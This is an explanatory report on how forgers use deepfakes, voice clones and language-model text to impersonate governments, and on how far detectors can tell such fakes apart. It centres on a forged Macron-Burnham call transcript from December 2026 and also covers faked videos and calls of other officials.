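# Deepfakes and synthetic text that impersonate governments, and the problem of detecting them

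## How governments are impersonated and what a detector can tell

Forgers impersonate a government when they fabricate speech, video, images or documents and pass them off as coming from a state, its leaders or its agencies. The practice is much older than computers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) begins its history of imitated writing with medieval political forgeries. Generative AI, software trained on large collections of text, sound or pictures to produce new ones, has made forgery cheaper and extended it to voices and moving faces. By 1997, researchers had automated the process of altering a speaker's mouth movements to match new speech. The word "deepfake" appeared in 2017 on Reddit, where hobbyists were swapping celebrities' faces into films.

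Researchers and companies have responded with detectors, programs that judge from an item's content whether a machine made or altered it. But a newsroom or a foreign ministry usually wants to know whether the government in question really issued the item.

### Basic terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that AI has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The line between deepfakes and ordinary editing is blurry. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from cropping and colour correction to wholly invented words and deeds. A news photograph with a digitally thinned crowd falls somewhere in the middle, because it changes the impression an event leaves without inventing anyone's words.

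A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, made from recordings of it. Synthetic text is text written wholly or partly by a language model. The law does not always treat the two together. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, limits its definition of a "deep fake" to image, audio and video content, though that content can depict places, objects and events as well as people. A minister's letter written by a language model falls outside that definition as long as it remains text.

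A forgery is an item that someone falsely presents as coming from a person or institution, whether a human or a machine made it. For example, someone can forge a memo without AI by typing it on a copied letterhead. If a ministry drafts a press release with a language model and then publishes it, the text is synthetic but not a forgery.

Fakes also make it easier for people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The benefit they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend, and it grows as the public learns how good fakes have become.

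### How the imitations work

Voice cloning turns a typed script into speech in someone else's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A network trained to tell speakers apart converts a recording of the target into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about the voice. Another network uses the script and the embedding to predict the speech, often as a spectrogram, a map of how much energy each frequency carries from moment to moment. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. Because the networks have already been trained on many speakers, the forger doesn't need to train anything for a new target, and a few seconds of audio can be enough. Interviews and press conferences supply that for almost any minister. Short or noisy samples give worse results, and the embedding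 captures rhythm and emotion poorly. A related technique, voice conversion, starts from an impostor's speech instead of a script and changes the timbre to the target's while keeping the words.

*BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fakes for testing detectors, sorts methods of faking faces by what they change. Face swapping puts the target's identity onto another person's moving face and keeps that person's expressions and head movements. Lip synchronisation keeps the identity and redraws the mouth to fit new audio, so a forger with a voice clone can change what a president says in a real address. Talking-head animation generates the entire performance from a portrait. Early face swaps needed fresh training for each person, according to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of what deepfake detectors respond to; later systems handle faces they were not trained on, and recent ones use diffusion models,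 which learn to rebuild a picture step by step out of noise. Whatever the method, the software has to find and align the face, generate new frames, and keep light, lips and eyes consistent between frames. Blending, colour matching and re-encoding come last. Gazis and colleagues point out that these last steps hide the obvious flaws but can leave subtler ones, such as odd compression patterns, for detectors to find.

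A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Gupta and Ishihara describe two main ways a forger can steer it towards an official's style, which are retraining the model on the official's writings (fine-tuning) and pasting samples into the prompt. For a famous politician, the name alone may be enough. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked three models for tweets on a given policy topic in the style of Donald Trump or Barack Obama, without supplying samples.

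Stylometry, which infers who or what wrote a text from measurable features of its style, detects imitations better than human readers do. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions that guests had faced on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the guests' real answers. Alsadhan, however, found the imitation tweets highly detectable from eight stylistic features, above all how predictable the wording was, though the models dated from 2024. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026 on ordinary people's product reviews, and most still fell short of the target's style. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely by copying whole phrases from the writing sample.

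This evidence does not show how well a model can imitate a ministry's writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which models imitated news articles and emails better than forum posts and blogs. Official communiqués are formulaic and many people work on each one, so they are presumably among the easier texts to imitate.

### The forms impersonation takes

The same tools serve quite different deceptions, and the intended victim changes with the form.

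- A leader's speech, usually on video, aims at the public at home or abroad, and sometimes at another government. In spring 2025 someone made a bogus video of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, saying he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite internet service, according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025).

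- A private call or message from an official aims at chosen individuals. The impostor in Michigan Public's headline wrote to people in government. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) adds officials' relatives and acquaintances to the list of targets, and dates the activity back to 2023. Typically the impostor sends a text or an AI-generated voice message on a subject the target knows well, and almost at once proposes moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. There the impostor may ask about trade or security negotiations, or request a passport copy, a money transfer, or a code that opens the target's contact list. An earlier FBI warning explains the value of the contacts: they supply both the next victims and the next people to impersonate.

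- A leaked transcript or memo aims at the allies and voters of the government it embarrasses. It can also aim at the forger's own side, as with the forged Macron–Burnham call of December 2026, the subject of Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026). The form has a built-in excuse, since nobody expects to find a secret document on an official website.

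- A copied ministry website aims at citizens looking for rules or forms, and at journalists who might quote it. The forger reproduces the layout and logo under a slightly different web address and relies on readers who arrive through a link and never look at the address bar.

- An agency's video notice aims at people who would act on the agency's advice, such as voters or travellers. A logo, some stock footage and a narrator are enough. No known official need appear, which leaves an investigator with no real face or voice to compare.

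### Origin, authenticity and truth

People who ask whether such an item is "real" may mean any of three things.

An item's origin is whether a human or a machine produced it. If a press officer has a language model draft an announcement and then releases it, the announcement has a machine origin.

A document or recording is authentic if the person or institution named as its source really issued or said it. A fake cabinet memo typed by a forger is written by a human but is not authentic.

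An item is true if its claims are correct. A finance minister who quotes the wrong inflation figure in a genuine speech says something authentic but false.

Any combination of these answers is possible (a forged notice from an election office can give the correct polling date), and most detectors address only origin. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a detector that can identify machine-written text can also identify false text. After training on examples from the particular generator, the detector separated machine from human writing with 83 to 95 percent accuracy, even in articles where a machine had written only one sentence. The researchers then trained the same detector to separate true from false. When one language model had written both the true and the false additions to CNN articles, accuracy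 was 71 percent. When the researchers made New York Times articles false by deleting one "not" or "no" and inserting another elsewhere, accuracy fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance. One volunteer who could look facts up did clearly better than another who could not. The models in that study are long obsolete, but the explanation does not depend on their quality. A language model writes in the same style whether or not a sentence is true, so style gives a detector little evidence of truth.

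Schuster and colleagues were more hopeful about impersonation, because a detector that distinguishes machine-written from human-written text can expose a machine posing as a human author. This works only as long as the real author writes without a machine. They warn that results from tests that include no legitimate use of language models may not predict how well a detector performs when honest writers use them too. Government press offices are likely to have such writers.

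Other methods look at where an item came from. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts into its output so that someone can recognise the output later, and it is evidence of origin. A provenance record, as in the technical standard C2PA, is signed data attached to a file that states who made the file and how they edited it. If the reader has reason to trust the signature, the record is evidence that the file is authentic, but neither a record nor a watermark shows whether the content is true.

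### What a detector's numbers mean

A detector typically gives each item a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to treat an item as fake. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that do.

Suppose a tester runs nine recordings of a minister through a detector. The four fakes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five genuine recordings score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The two rates then depend on where the tester draws the line:

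| Threshold | Fakes flagged | True positive rate | Genuine items flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The four fakes and five genuine recordings here form 20 pairs. The fakes at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five genuine recordings, the fake at 0.6 outscores four, and the fake at 0.3 outscores three. The fake therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

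The measure works for any two groups. Gupta and Ishihara used it to choose a tool for comparing writing styles, and the best one scored 0.96 at distinguishing pairs of reviews by the same author from pairs by different authors. Research on synthetic voices often reports the equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags genuine speech.

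A detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold a user needs. In the example, the AUROC is 0.85, yet a press office that insisted on catching every fake would have to reject two of the minister's five genuine recordings. How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all the items checked.

### The available evidence and its weak points

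Case reports are the most vivid evidence but also the most skewed, because they describe only the fakes that somebody caught. They would omit, for example, a voice clone that an ambassador never discovered was fake. Investigations of whole campaigns can link many forgeries to one operator, but they tend to focus on groups that researchers already watch, and their attributions may rest on leaks or unnamed sources that outsiders cannot check.

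Experiments can show how often people are fooled under known conditions, but those conditions are unusual. Participants judge isolated clips and often know that some are fake, and Sun and colleagues report that this knowledge affects how well listeners do. Tests of detectors have a similar problem, which Sun and colleagues call benchmark overfitting. It occurs when a detector learns quirks of one dataset that don't carry over to real-world recordings.

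Researchers can study in theory what any detector could achieve, however well engineered, but their conclusions depend on what they assume about forgers and honest writers. Tests of watermarks and provenance records cover systems already in use, but they mostly involve files that were marked to begin with, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark.

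## The forged Macron-Burnham transcript of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 an anonymous user called Well-wisher81 posted on the blogging platform Medium what looked like the transcript of a telephone call between Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. It consisted of two pages of Japanese and an English translation. Within three days Russia's foreign minister had vouched for the document, his ministry had called in two ambassadors over it, and American envoys had reportedly brought it up in talks on ending the war in Ukraine. France and Britain say the call never happened. The forgery was only text, about 550 words of clumsy dialogue.

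### The text

Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026), a fact check, reproduces the English version in full. The two leaders supposedly spoke on 16 October 2026. In the transcript, Macron wants to keep Ukraine in the conflict until at least 2029, by which time cooperation with Germany should have removed the Russian threat. Until then, he wants Moscow to think that Europe is ready to talk about peace. Burnham praises an "operation" involving Viktor Orbán, the former Hungarian prime minister, and offers help from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, with Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Macron says that Russians have been Asians since Ivan the Terrible. Burnham wants to drive them "back into the steppes" and make Russia lose both Crimea and Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. He adds that his MI6 experts are sure Russia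 would not use nuclear weapons to save Kaliningrad.

### How it spread

The Medium account had no other posts, and for a day hardly anyone in Russia seems to have noticed this one. According to the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo, whose findings Lisova (2026) summarises in *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript*, the South African site CAJ News Africa ran the story and two other South African outlets copied it. In 2019 CAJ had republished material from a news agency linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. The commentator Burrell (2026), in *The Long Con of the Fake Macron-Burnham Transcript*, calls this route information laundering, in which someone plants a story abroad so that Russian media can report it as independent foreign news.

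The story spread quickly in Russia on the evening of 2 December. Agentstvo timed the first posts on pro-war Telegram channels at 21:14 Moscow time. The independent Russian outlet Meduza (2026) names two of the earliest authors, the channel WarGonzo and Alexander Kots, a war correspondent for the tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, who posted within minutes of each other. By 21:27, the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti had both published reports citing Kots, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had condemned the two leaders' "chauvinism". More than 1,900 posts about the text appeared on Telegram in just over three hours.

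On 3 December the defence ministry said that European leaders planned to isolate Kaliningrad by the start of 2027, and a deputy prime minister said on television that the region had enough supplies to withstand a siege. Lenta.ru's *Britain Makes a Statement on the Transcript of the Macron-Burnham Conversation* (2026) brought London's first denial to Russian readers at 16:16 Moscow time, about 19 hours after the first Telegram posts. The French foreign ministry rejected the text the same day, and Moscow said it was summoning both countries' ambassadors.

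The British ambassador, Nigel Casey, spent around half an hour at the foreign ministry on 4 December, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026). At 16:03 GMT that day, almost 46 hours after the first Telegram posts, the Prime Minister's Office published the two governments' denial, *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (2026). By then Medium had suspended the account.

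Also on 4 December, the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner raised the transcript at a meeting with European national security advisers, which Ukrainian officials joined online. Zadorozhnyy (2026) reported this in *'Everyone was in shock'*, a Kyiv Independent article that relies on anonymous sources. One source thought the envoys did not believe the text but "played along". Another said they urged the Europeans to deny it publicly if it was false. London and Paris had both publicly denied it the day before.

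Published accounts of the case differ on several details. Two more sources are *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026), an AFP story published by The New Indian Express, and *Fake Macron-Burnham "Transcript" Causes Russian Diplomatic Escalation* (2026), a Ukrainian digest published by h.ua. The digest is the weakest of the sources because some of its passages are AI-generated.

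| Detail | One account | Another account | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the Medium post | 1 December (Meduza, Lisova) | 30 November (Lead Stories) | Yes, if the post went up late in the evening, American time |
| First appearance | CAJ News Africa, before Medium (Meduza) | Two anonymous blogging platforms, a day before the African sites (Burrell) | No |
| The account's followers | None when the story took off (Lisova) | 16 on the morning of 3 December (Meduza) | Yes, the publicity could have brought 16 |
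| First Telegram posts | Around 21:00 (Meduza) | 21:14 (Lisova) | Yes, the first time is a rounded one |
| Summoning of the ambassadors | Thursday 3 December (The New Indian Express) | Friday 4 December (Prime Minister's Office) | Yes, Moscow announced it on Thursday and Casey went on Friday |

Only the order of first appearance affects the investigation. If CAJ had the story before Well-wisher81 posted it, the site must have got the text elsewhere, perhaps directly from the forger. h.ua reports that an unsigned copy with the same English text and the same mistakes appeared on the anonymous publishing service Telegraph on 30 November, which may be where CAJ found it. That would make the Medium post a second outlet for the forgery and not its source.

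### Moscow's case for the text

Russian officials repeatedly said the transcript was authentic. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said he had "all grounds to believe" it, and the Kremlin said it had examined the document "very carefully", as The New Indian Express reported. Neither produced a recording, an original file or a named witness.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov did give a reason to believe the transcript, saying that Moscow knows the mood of Europe's elites well and that the transcript matches it (Karpenko, 2026, *Downing Street Tries to Justify Itself over Transcript of Conversation with Macron*, on the Russian state news site Vesti). The argument is weak because a forger would also write what the intended readers already believe, so the match is about as likely in a forgery as in a real transcript. Burrell sees the same match as a sign of forgery. To her, the dialogue reads like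 a list of Kremlin talking points, such as that Europe forces Ukraine to fight and that British intelligence is behind Orbán's fall.

Kots told Vesti that the transcript contained Japanese because whoever tapped the call wanted to cover their tracks, and that no state would post an intercept on its own foreign ministry's website. *Kots Explains the Japanese in the Published Macron-Burnham Transcript* (Mironov, 2026) adds that he thought nobody was likely to trace the organisation behind the bugging. A leaker might well behave that way, but this only explains why there is no evidence, and it would explain that equally well if there had been no call.

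Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, conceded that the transcript might be fake while raising the possibility of a nuclear strike over it. *Fake Russia call between leaders of UK and France could fuel escalation* (Cole, 2026) quotes a Russian Telegram channel that called the transcript "an utterly obvious and very poorly executed fake".

Peskov also said the two leaders were planning a nuclear war with Russia, and that this followed "directly" from the conversation. News Made Clear's *What does the purported transcript of Macron and Burnham’s conversation say?* (2026) compared his words with two versions of the text. Nuclear weapons come up in two passages, and in both the country that might use them is Russia, so Peskov's account would be false even if the transcript were authentic.

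### The British and French reply

A Downing Street spokeswoman told Lead Stories that the transcript was fake and that the leaders had not spoken on 16 October. Macron's press office called the transcript "quite obviously" fake news and said Russian propaganda deserved no publicity. In the joint statement, the two governments said they "vehemently deny the existence of this call".

The French foreign ministry also tried mockery, with less success. It posted on X an English copy of the transcript dated 16 October 2008, when neither man held his present office, with the comment "Leaked: time travel exists". But the Medium version is dated 2026, and Lavrov had also spoken of October "of this year". The ministry had checked a copy when it needed the earliest version. As News Made Clear points out, the wrong year on one copy is not evidence against every version. The 2008 date may have come from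 the Japanese calendar, which numbers years by the emperor's reign, since 2026 is year 8 of the current era, Reiwa. Pro-Kremlin media were quick to use the ministry's mistake. *Lost in Translation* (2026), published by Life.ru, a site that Russia's digital ministry helps to fund, correctly told readers that Paris had muddled the years while trying to refute the document.

### Evidence in the text itself

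The language errors are the most obvious evidence. In the English version, Burnham says "we must make ensure", and Macron says the leaders will have to "draw it" where he evidently means to draw the negotiations out. "Germans" appears twice without "the". Japanese and Russian have no articles, so this omission would fit a translation from either language.

The Japanese text has worse problems. According to InternetUA's *An Obvious Fake* (2026), Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist in Kyiv, found that it mixes full-width and half-width digits in a single line, spells the word for "countries" phonetically instead of using its usual characters, and omits a letter from the word for "preparation". It also gives Burnham's first name as *Enji*, whereas Japanese writers render the English "Andy" as *Andī*. Hirano thinks the writer was working from the Cyrillic spelling, which begins with an E. Burrell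 identifies two more traces of Russian. The Japanese text puts a hyphen in "MI6", as Russians do. And where Macron worries about weak points in "our carriers" in the English text, the Japanese text refers to launch vehicles. The Russian word *nositeli*, the standard term for weapons delivery systems, would account for both "carriers" and "launch vehicles".

Hirano is not neutral, since he has worked as an editor at Ukraine's state news agency and Ukraine awarded him an order this year. But anyone who reads Japanese can check his examples. Together with Burrell's, they make it likely that the supposed original was translated from a language written in Cyrillic. This undermines the document's title on Medium, which gives Japanese as the source language. It does not identify the writer, because Russians, Ukrainians and Bulgarians all use Cyrillic. It also does not rule out a real call, because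 the Japanese might contain the same traces if a Russian agency had intercepted a conversation, translated it for its own files and then leaked it in disguise.

The implausible phrasing is harder to weigh, because people do say surprising things in private and how plausible a line seems depends on what the reader already thinks of the speakers. The two leaders keep telling each other things both would know, and Burrell asks whether anyone can imagine two European politicians bringing up Ivan the Terrible or the steppes. Most readers will agree with her, but Peskov found the same lines entirely in character.

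The odd choice of Japanese was useful to a forger. As Burrell notes, readers can blame stilted English on the translation. Translation also defeats stylometry, which relies heavily on a writer's unconscious habits, such as how often he uses "of" or "but", how long his sentences run and which stock phrases he likes. A translator replaces all of these, so even a genuine transcript would preserve mainly Burnham's subjects and the order of his arguments, which a forger can invent.

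The transcript also contains fewer than 300 words attributed to each man, and note-takers usually tidy up what people say. Even an analyst with hours of Macron's recorded speeches would have almost nothing to compare them with.

### Evidence outside the text

Readers can check a transcript against published call records without relying on its style. After a leader talks to a foreign counterpart, the press office often issues a readout, a short official summary. Downing Street says gov.uk carries all readouts of the prime minister's conversations with other world leaders, and there is none for a call with Macron on 16 October.

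The absence of a readout on Gov.uk is good evidence against a routine call on that date, but poor evidence against the call described in the transcript. Its strength depends on how often the office publishes readouts of calls that took place. If it does so for nine in ten ordinary calls, a missing readout cuts the odds that one took place to a tenth of what they were. However, the transcript describes a conspiracy, and no press office would publish a summary of that. The chance of a readout for a secret call is close to zero, so its absence leaves the odds almost unchanged.

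Downing Street went further and said the leaders had not spoken at all that day. That claim is easier to disprove, because one phone log or a few seconds of audio could do it. Russian officials, who insist the call was real, have produced neither. News Made Clear found no publicly verifiable recording. It also found that Macron was at a European Council meeting in Brussels on 16 October, where he spoke publicly about his talks with Ukraine's president, but this adds little because he could still have made a phone call.

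Call records would have helped much less against a more careful forger, who could have checked gov.uk and picked a day when Macron and Burnham really did speak. The British government would then have had to admit that the call took place and dispute what was said in private.

Well-wisher81's post is suspect because it offered nothing to check. Lead Stories notes that it did not identify a source or explain where the document came from. A real leaker who wanted people to believe the text could have attached a fragment of the recording. The new account and the missing source are weaker evidence of forgery, since a genuine leaker would probably also open a new account and hide their identity. For the same reason, nobody expects a leak to carry an official signature.

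The speed of the spread is good evidence about the people who promoted the text, because the agencies and the foreign ministry could have done little in 13 minutes to verify an anonymous post in Japanese, unless they had seen it earlier. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, called the affair "a coordinated information campaign", according to ABC News. Cole cites an anonymous claim on a Russian Telegram channel that federal media resented orders to report the transcript because it was so obviously false. But coordination is weak evidence about whether the call happened, because a government might promote a genuine leak in the same way.

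Together, the evidence makes a strong case for forgery, though no single piece is decisive. The document's stated origin is false, both supposed speakers have denied a specific and checkable event, and the state with the most to gain from proving the transcript genuine has supplied no proof.

### Who was behind it

Meduza attributes the idea to political strategists at the Social Design Agency who work for Russia's presidential administration. It cites unnamed sources close to the Kremlin's domestic policy team. One source said the aim was to sideline Europe in the peace talks.

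Outsiders cannot check who these people are or how they know. Meduza's reporters presumably have contacts who would know, but sources inside a government can also have reasons to blame a particular contractor. The day after Meduza's report, Peskov said the transcript made European participation in the talks "very problematic". That fits the motive, but a well-informed person could have predicted it, since Russia's objection to European participation was well known. Nobody has published internal documents, payment records or technical data linking the agency to the Medium account. Casey told reporters in Moscow that the question was why someone had done it, and that he hoped to find out.

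### Human or machine

No one has shown that a machine wrote any part of the transcript. Hirano makes the only detailed argument about this, and he thinks a careless person with a weak command of the language wrote the Japanese. He accepts that one could suspect machine translation, but he thinks an AI would not have spelled "countries" phonetically, and he says the missing letter is typical of people learning Japanese.

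His argument does not cover the English version, which Burrell considers the better of the two. Different people, or a person and a program, may have written the two versions. A forger can also ask a language model to make a learner's mistakes. So it is still unclear who or what wrote the transcript.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not establish whether the transcript was authentic. If someone had secretly recorded a real call and run the recording through translation software, the published text would be machine-written but would still report what the two men said. If Hirano is right, a person with poor Japanese translated the text by hand, but that person could have been translating either a real intercepted call or an invented one.

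### What one case can establish

The affair suggests that a forgery does not have to be good to reach a diplomatic negotiation. Readers spotted language errors in this one within hours, yet if the Kyiv Independent's sources are right, it went from Telegram to a meeting of national security advisers in only two days. Better detection would probably have changed little because, by those sources' account, the envoys raised the text after both governments had denied it and seem not to have believed it themselves.

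It is not known how many people the transcript convinced. The 1,900 Telegram posts about it include some by sceptics. RIA Novosti's post on Peskov's remarks had about 180,000 views when News Made Clear checked, but Telegram counts views rather than separate readers, and people who viewed the post did not necessarily believe it.

The transcript's effect on the talks is just as hard to isolate. The talks had already stalled, and according to Zadorozhnyy, Witkoff and Kushner were already blaming the Europeans and Ukraine's president for that. Russia might have found another pretext to exclude Europe without it. In December 2025, during an earlier round of talks, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack one of Vladimir Putin's residences.

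Like other case reports, this one is a poor guide to forgeries in general, because the transcript became famous through a government's promotion and its easily found mistakes. If no ministry had picked it up, it might still be on Medium with no followers. A fluent forgery in English, dated to a day when the two leaders did speak, might have been used in the same talks without anyone being able to prove it false.

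## Case reports of officials' faked voices and faces

The forger of the Macron-Burnham transcript needed only text. Other forgers fake an official's voice or face, and either publish the result or use it to approach a chosen person in private. Once a fake speech is public, the supposed speaker can deny it and anyone can look for the original footage. But a foreign minister who receives a fake voice message has no original to compare it with, and may have only minutes to decide whether to answer.

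### Public broadcasts

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers took over the news ticker of the Ukraine 24 television channel. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the false text told Ukrainians to give up their weapons and said that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv after failing to take Donbas. In a video of about a minute that appeared the same day, Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. Michigan Public (2022) reported that hackers placed the video on a Ukrainian news website, and it also spread on social media.

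DFRLab examined a copy of the faked video from a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called Operational. The file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload, but the forger may have finished earlier, since saving a video again can reset that timestamp. Accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, helped spread the call to surrender.

The channel confirmed the hack, and Zelensky filmed a reply the same day, calling the messages a childish provocation. Many viewers would have recognized the fake without his reply. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) pointed out that the head was the wrong size for the body.

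John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the fake video of Zelensky was unconvincing and that Zelensky could answer it quickly. The Ukrainian public was also prepared, because officials had warned of such videos for weeks and military intelligence had released a video about them that month. One case cannot show how much each of these factors limited the fake's effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, plausibly judged that the fake did no damage, though it did not measure the effect.

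A few days later, a fake video of Vladimir Putin announcing surrender circulated. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* traced it to a speech the Kremlin had posted on 21 February. The forger had changed the mouth and left the other movements mostly unchanged. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist who shared the video, soon admitted it was fake and praised it as better made than the Zelensky one.

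Forgers have repeatedly used the theme of surrender. In one video, Oleksandr Syrskyi, who then commanded Ukraine's ground forces, seemed to tell his troops to surrender. Online.UA's *Russians are spreading Syrskyy's deep fake* noted odd skin colour, unnatural mouth movements and mistakes in the Ukrainian. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, described a similar fake of the official Rostyslav Shurma, whose expressions did not match his voice and whose Ukrainian sentences contained Russian phrases. The language mistakes came from whoever wrote or voiced the script, so removing them would take a competent translator rather than better video software.

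In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels distributed deepfakes in which two members of Ukraine's parliament appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). RIA Novosti's single post about Peskov's comments on the Macron-Burnham transcript drew more views. gen-ai.news suggests that even partly believable clips can weaken trust in what the same lawmakers say later, but view counts cannot show whether this happens. The article names neither lawmaker and does not say when or how anyone refuted the clips.

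Lesser-known politicians may be easier to fake than a president, because fewer viewers know their faces and voices. *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, gives an extreme example from Senegal. After Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidency in March 2024, social media users spread a video in which he seemed to disparage France. The video showed a 2021 speech by Ousmane Sonko, the leader of Faye's party. The forger had replaced Sonko's French with AI-generated English, presumably for foreigners who had never seen either man. The deepfake had been on YouTube since September 2023.

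### The Indian and Russian foreign ministers

Two fake videos from early November 2026 concerned relations between India and Russia. In one, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, seemed to complain that a Russian minister had responded to his call for peace by sarcastically telling him to settle India's conflict with China first. Mathrubhumi's *Fake claims of Russian minister mocking S. Jaishankar* (2026) quotes a version of the taunt that mentions a Chinese advance of 25 to 30 kilometres. In the other video, Sergei Lavrov seemed to say that trade gave India no right to interfere in Russia's foreign policy.

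In *Fact-Check*, an article for the Indian news site The Quint, Anika K (2026) used a reverse image search to trace the Jaishankar clip to footage from Atlanta that the news agency ANI had posted on 1 November. In the footage, Jaishankar discusses a G20 meeting and the protection of merchant ships, grain exports and energy sites. He does not mention a sarcastic reply.

Anika K also ran the clip through three detection services. Hiya and Hive both flagged the audio as AI-generated, Hive with a score of 99.4 percent. Six of the detectors available on the site DeepFake-O-Meter also flagged the clip, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the site's detectors did not flag it. The ANI footage is better evidence that the statement is not authentic, because anyone can compare the two versions.

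The Indian foreign ministry's fact-checking account called the Jaishankar clip fake about 41 hours after ANI posted the original, and called the Lavrov clip fake a little over four hours later. These times come from X's post ID numbers, which encode when each post was made. If the forger worked from ANI's post, the Jaishankar fake had less than two days to circulate before the ministry challenged it.

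The Lavrov clip had more visible consequences. Webindia123's *Delhi Police registers FIR over doctored video of Russian FM* (2026) reports that the lawyer Prashant Bhushan shared it on X, calling it a "tight slap" against the Indian government. India's foreign ministry and the Russian embassy both said it was fake. Delhi Police opened a case over its circulation, citing forgery, public mischief and defamation. Original footage would be stronger evidence than the denials, since both governments would also have had reason to deny a real insult. Anika K says both videos went viral but gives no view counts, and neither account measures any effect on public opinion.

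A month later, a fake video showed the European Union's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, criticizing the country. According to Prokerala's *MEA debunks fake video featuring EU Ambassador, warns against AI-generated content* (2026), it appeared shortly before the two sides were due to sign a trade agreement. India's foreign ministry and the EU delegation denounced the video, and the delegation told people to rely only on official sources.

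People may keep posting a fake after the official it impersonates has denied it. In May 2026 the Indian member of parliament Shashi Tharoor went to court over repeated deepfakes, including one in which he seemed to praise Pakistan's diplomacy. The Delhi High Court ordered X to remove that video and told Meta to keep certain Instagram clips blocked, The Week (2026) reported.

### Fakes that someone important believed

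In January 2025, a fake message from Donald Trump to Putin appears to have convinced at least one Russian legislator. VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* quotes Andrey Isayev, a member of Russia's lower house of parliament, who complained that Trump had "threatened our president rather rudely" and reminded Putin of Qaddafi's fate. Isayev's remark is better evidence that people believed the fake than any view count, but it concerns only one man, and a politician can have reasons to treat a useful fake as real.

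Some public fakes pose as private conversations. The Turkish outlet Aydinlik published a video in which Syrskyi and Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's former chief of staff, seemed to discuss bribing the American senator Lindsey Graham to secure weapons. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* found that some of the footage of Syrskyi came from reports he had delivered a year earlier, with new audio. Official denials are less effective against an invented secret conversation, such as the Macron-Burnham transcript, because people would expect the supposed speakers to deny it even if it were real. When a forger reuses real footage, however, finding the original can expose the fake without relying on a denial.

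### Private approaches

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. The impostor had arranged the call by email. According to a warning from Senate security staff to other offices, which the American press soon reported, the caller's face and voice matched Kuleba's in earlier meetings. But the caller's questions seemed wrong. They were about the coming American election and whether the senator supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, which the caller pressed him to answer. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

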